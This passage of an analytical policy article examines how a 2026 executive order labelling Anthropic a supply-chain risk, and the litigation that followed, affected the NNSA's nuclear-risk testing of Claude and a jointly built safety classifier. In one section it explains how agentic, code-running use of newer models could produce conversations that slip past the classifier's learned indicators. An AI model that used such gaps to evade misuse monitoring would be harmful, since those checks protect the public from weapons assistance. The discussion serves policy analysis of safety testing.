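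Lin's injunction should have removed the immediate threat. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* lists the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies it bound. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which the Energy Department posted on its website, barred these agencies from carrying out the President's order in any way. Lin delayed the injunction for seven days. The wider ban was still blocked on 8 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

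But the injunction didn't require anyone to work with Anthropic. Lin wrote that agencies could still do anything that had been lawful before the order, so NNSA could go back to testing Claude or drop it for reasons of its own. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, put Anthropic back on its lists. Neither the injunction nor the Energy Department's two statements show whether NNSA paused the tests, exempted them from the review or resumed them in April.

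The indirect evidence does not settle it either. In its complaint of 9 March, Anthropic cited the 2024 tests in the Top Secret cloud as a sign of the government's trust. It did not list an interruption of nuclear testing among the harms it had suffered, but it had little reason to, since it was suing over harm to itself. July's system card for Claude Opus 5 has no nuclear section, but Anthropic had already dropped nuclear weapons from its priority risks. Anthropic's August 2025 post about the classifier is still online and describes a working partnership, but the company wrote it six months before the order.

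Using Claude is also separate from testing it, though news about the two is easy to confuse. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) names Livermore, where Claude was available across a laboratory of nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, who used it for their own work. The laboratory could lose Claude as a tool while NNSA continued testing it elsewhere, or keep it after the tests had ended.

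NNSA may not have been a paying customer of Anthropic. Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending site, an $18,960 award from the State Department. Classified contracts would not appear there, and an agency that paid for Claude through Amazon would be listed as Amazon's customer. If NNSA had no contract with Anthropic, it had none to cancel, but the phrase "all use" could still cover the tests.

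### Threats from outside the Energy Department

Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic might have done more damage to the nuclear tests than the President's order did. NNSA had questioned Claude in data centres run by Amazon, which also sells cloud services to the military. Read literally, the ban would have made Amazon choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, so NNSA could have lost the use of those data centres for the tests even if it wanted to continue. The injunction lifted this threat in the spring, and the August judgment struck down the ban.

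The partnership also depended on the Pentagon, which had no part in it, for security clearances. Anthropic states in its complaint that the Pentagon had approved its facility clearance, which lets a company handle classified work, and that this clearance and those of its employees were still in place on 9 March. If the Pentagon had withdrawn them over autonomous weapons, NNSA might have had nobody at Anthropic with whom it could share a sensitive finding.

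### What would survive a break

Anthropic runs the classifier on its own servers to check its customers' conversations, so it could keep using the classifier without any agency's help. NNSA might be entitled to ask for its list of risk indicators back, depending on an agreement that neither side has published. Even then, the trained classifier would presumably still apply what it had learned from the list.

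Anthropic's staff could also keep correcting some mistakes, since they need no secret knowledge to see that a flagged conversation is only about the news. They would find it harder to deal with a new kind of suspicious conversation. The only versions of Claude that NNSA is known to have questioned date from 2024. If a later model can help with a step where those versions failed, people might start asking about that step, and NNSA would have had less reason to put it on its list.

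People also use newer models differently. In its complaint, Anthropic says Claude can write and run code and carry out open-ended tasks with little input from the user. A user could give Claude a set of calculations to do instead of asking a series of questions, and the conversation might contain few of the details that the classifier learned to detect. Anthropic could generate test conversations of this kind, but it would need NNSA to label the difficult ones.

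NNSA would keep its questions, its records of Claude's answers and specialists experienced in testing language models. It could use these resources to test another company's model, such as the copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. The old copies of Claude might still be in the Top Secret cloud, but Anthropic would learn little about its current models from tests of a 2024 one.

The Energy Department's actions in April matter because NNSA could not have tested new Claude models during a complete break, and Anthropic released several in the months after the order. About 50 partners received Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June and Opus 5 in July. If NNSA stopped at the end of February and waited for the August judgment, it missed all four. If it resumed as soon as the injunction took effect, it lost about five weeks and may not have missed any models.

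### Testing a model without buying it

A social media post about a military contract put the best documented nuclear tests of an AI model under review, although nobody had publicly found fault with the tests. This seems a strong argument against relying on voluntary partnerships. Anthropic could have ended the partnership just as easily. A company that needs NNSA to tell it whether its model is dangerous also has a reason to avoid arguments with the government on other subjects, including ones where it may be right.

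Making the tests compulsory would have helped only if Congress had done it by statute. President Biden had already instructed the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risk, but a president's instructions do not bind his successor. A statute would, but it would have to require NNSA to test the models as well as require companies to submit them. Otherwise, a developer could have to submit a model to an agency that had been ordered not to use it.

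One reply is that the government may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic accepts this. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. On this view, the safety work need not end with the contract, because the government can test a model without buying it, just as an aviation regulator certifies airliners it will never own.

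The government's conduct in 2026 partly supports this reply. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had an agreement with Anthropic that did not depend on any purchase. In May, with the Pentagon's label still in force, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Anthropic says it released Mythos 5 in June in collaboration with the government. Three days later, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These events concerned hacking far more than nuclear weapons, but they show that officials could deal with a model's dangers while refusing to be Anthropic's customer.

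The government's stated objection was also a customer's objection to the terms of use. In March the Justice Department said that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). On 20 November Michael complained that the company would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, restrictions that go beyond the two exceptions Anthropic describes. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as asking who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Such terms matter a great deal to a weapons developer, but much less to an NNSA specialist testing whether Claude gives dangerous answers.

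Some of the D.C. Circuit's reasons look like arguments for testing. The majority held Claude's refusals against it, but NNSA would want Claude to refuse when a stranger asks about weapon design. The majority also counted Anthropic's ability to update the model as a risk, but the company would use an update to correct a dangerous answer.

Trump's order did not distinguish between testing Anthropic's products and buying them. A specialist who types test questions into Claude is using it, and Trump's promise that the government would "not do business with them again" could cover even an unpaid partnership. In 2024 an NNSA official told Axios there was "a national security imperative" to test AI for nuclear and radiological risks. A one-sentence exemption for safety tests would have let that work continue without weakening the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic.

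Even with an exemption, NNSA would depend on Anthropic to supply each new model for an approved computer or let Amazon do so. The government could try to force the company to cooperate. Before the order, Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude on their terms, but they did not do so. A company under such an order might hand over only the model, and NNSA would also want a version without trained refusals and engineers willing to act on the agency's findings.
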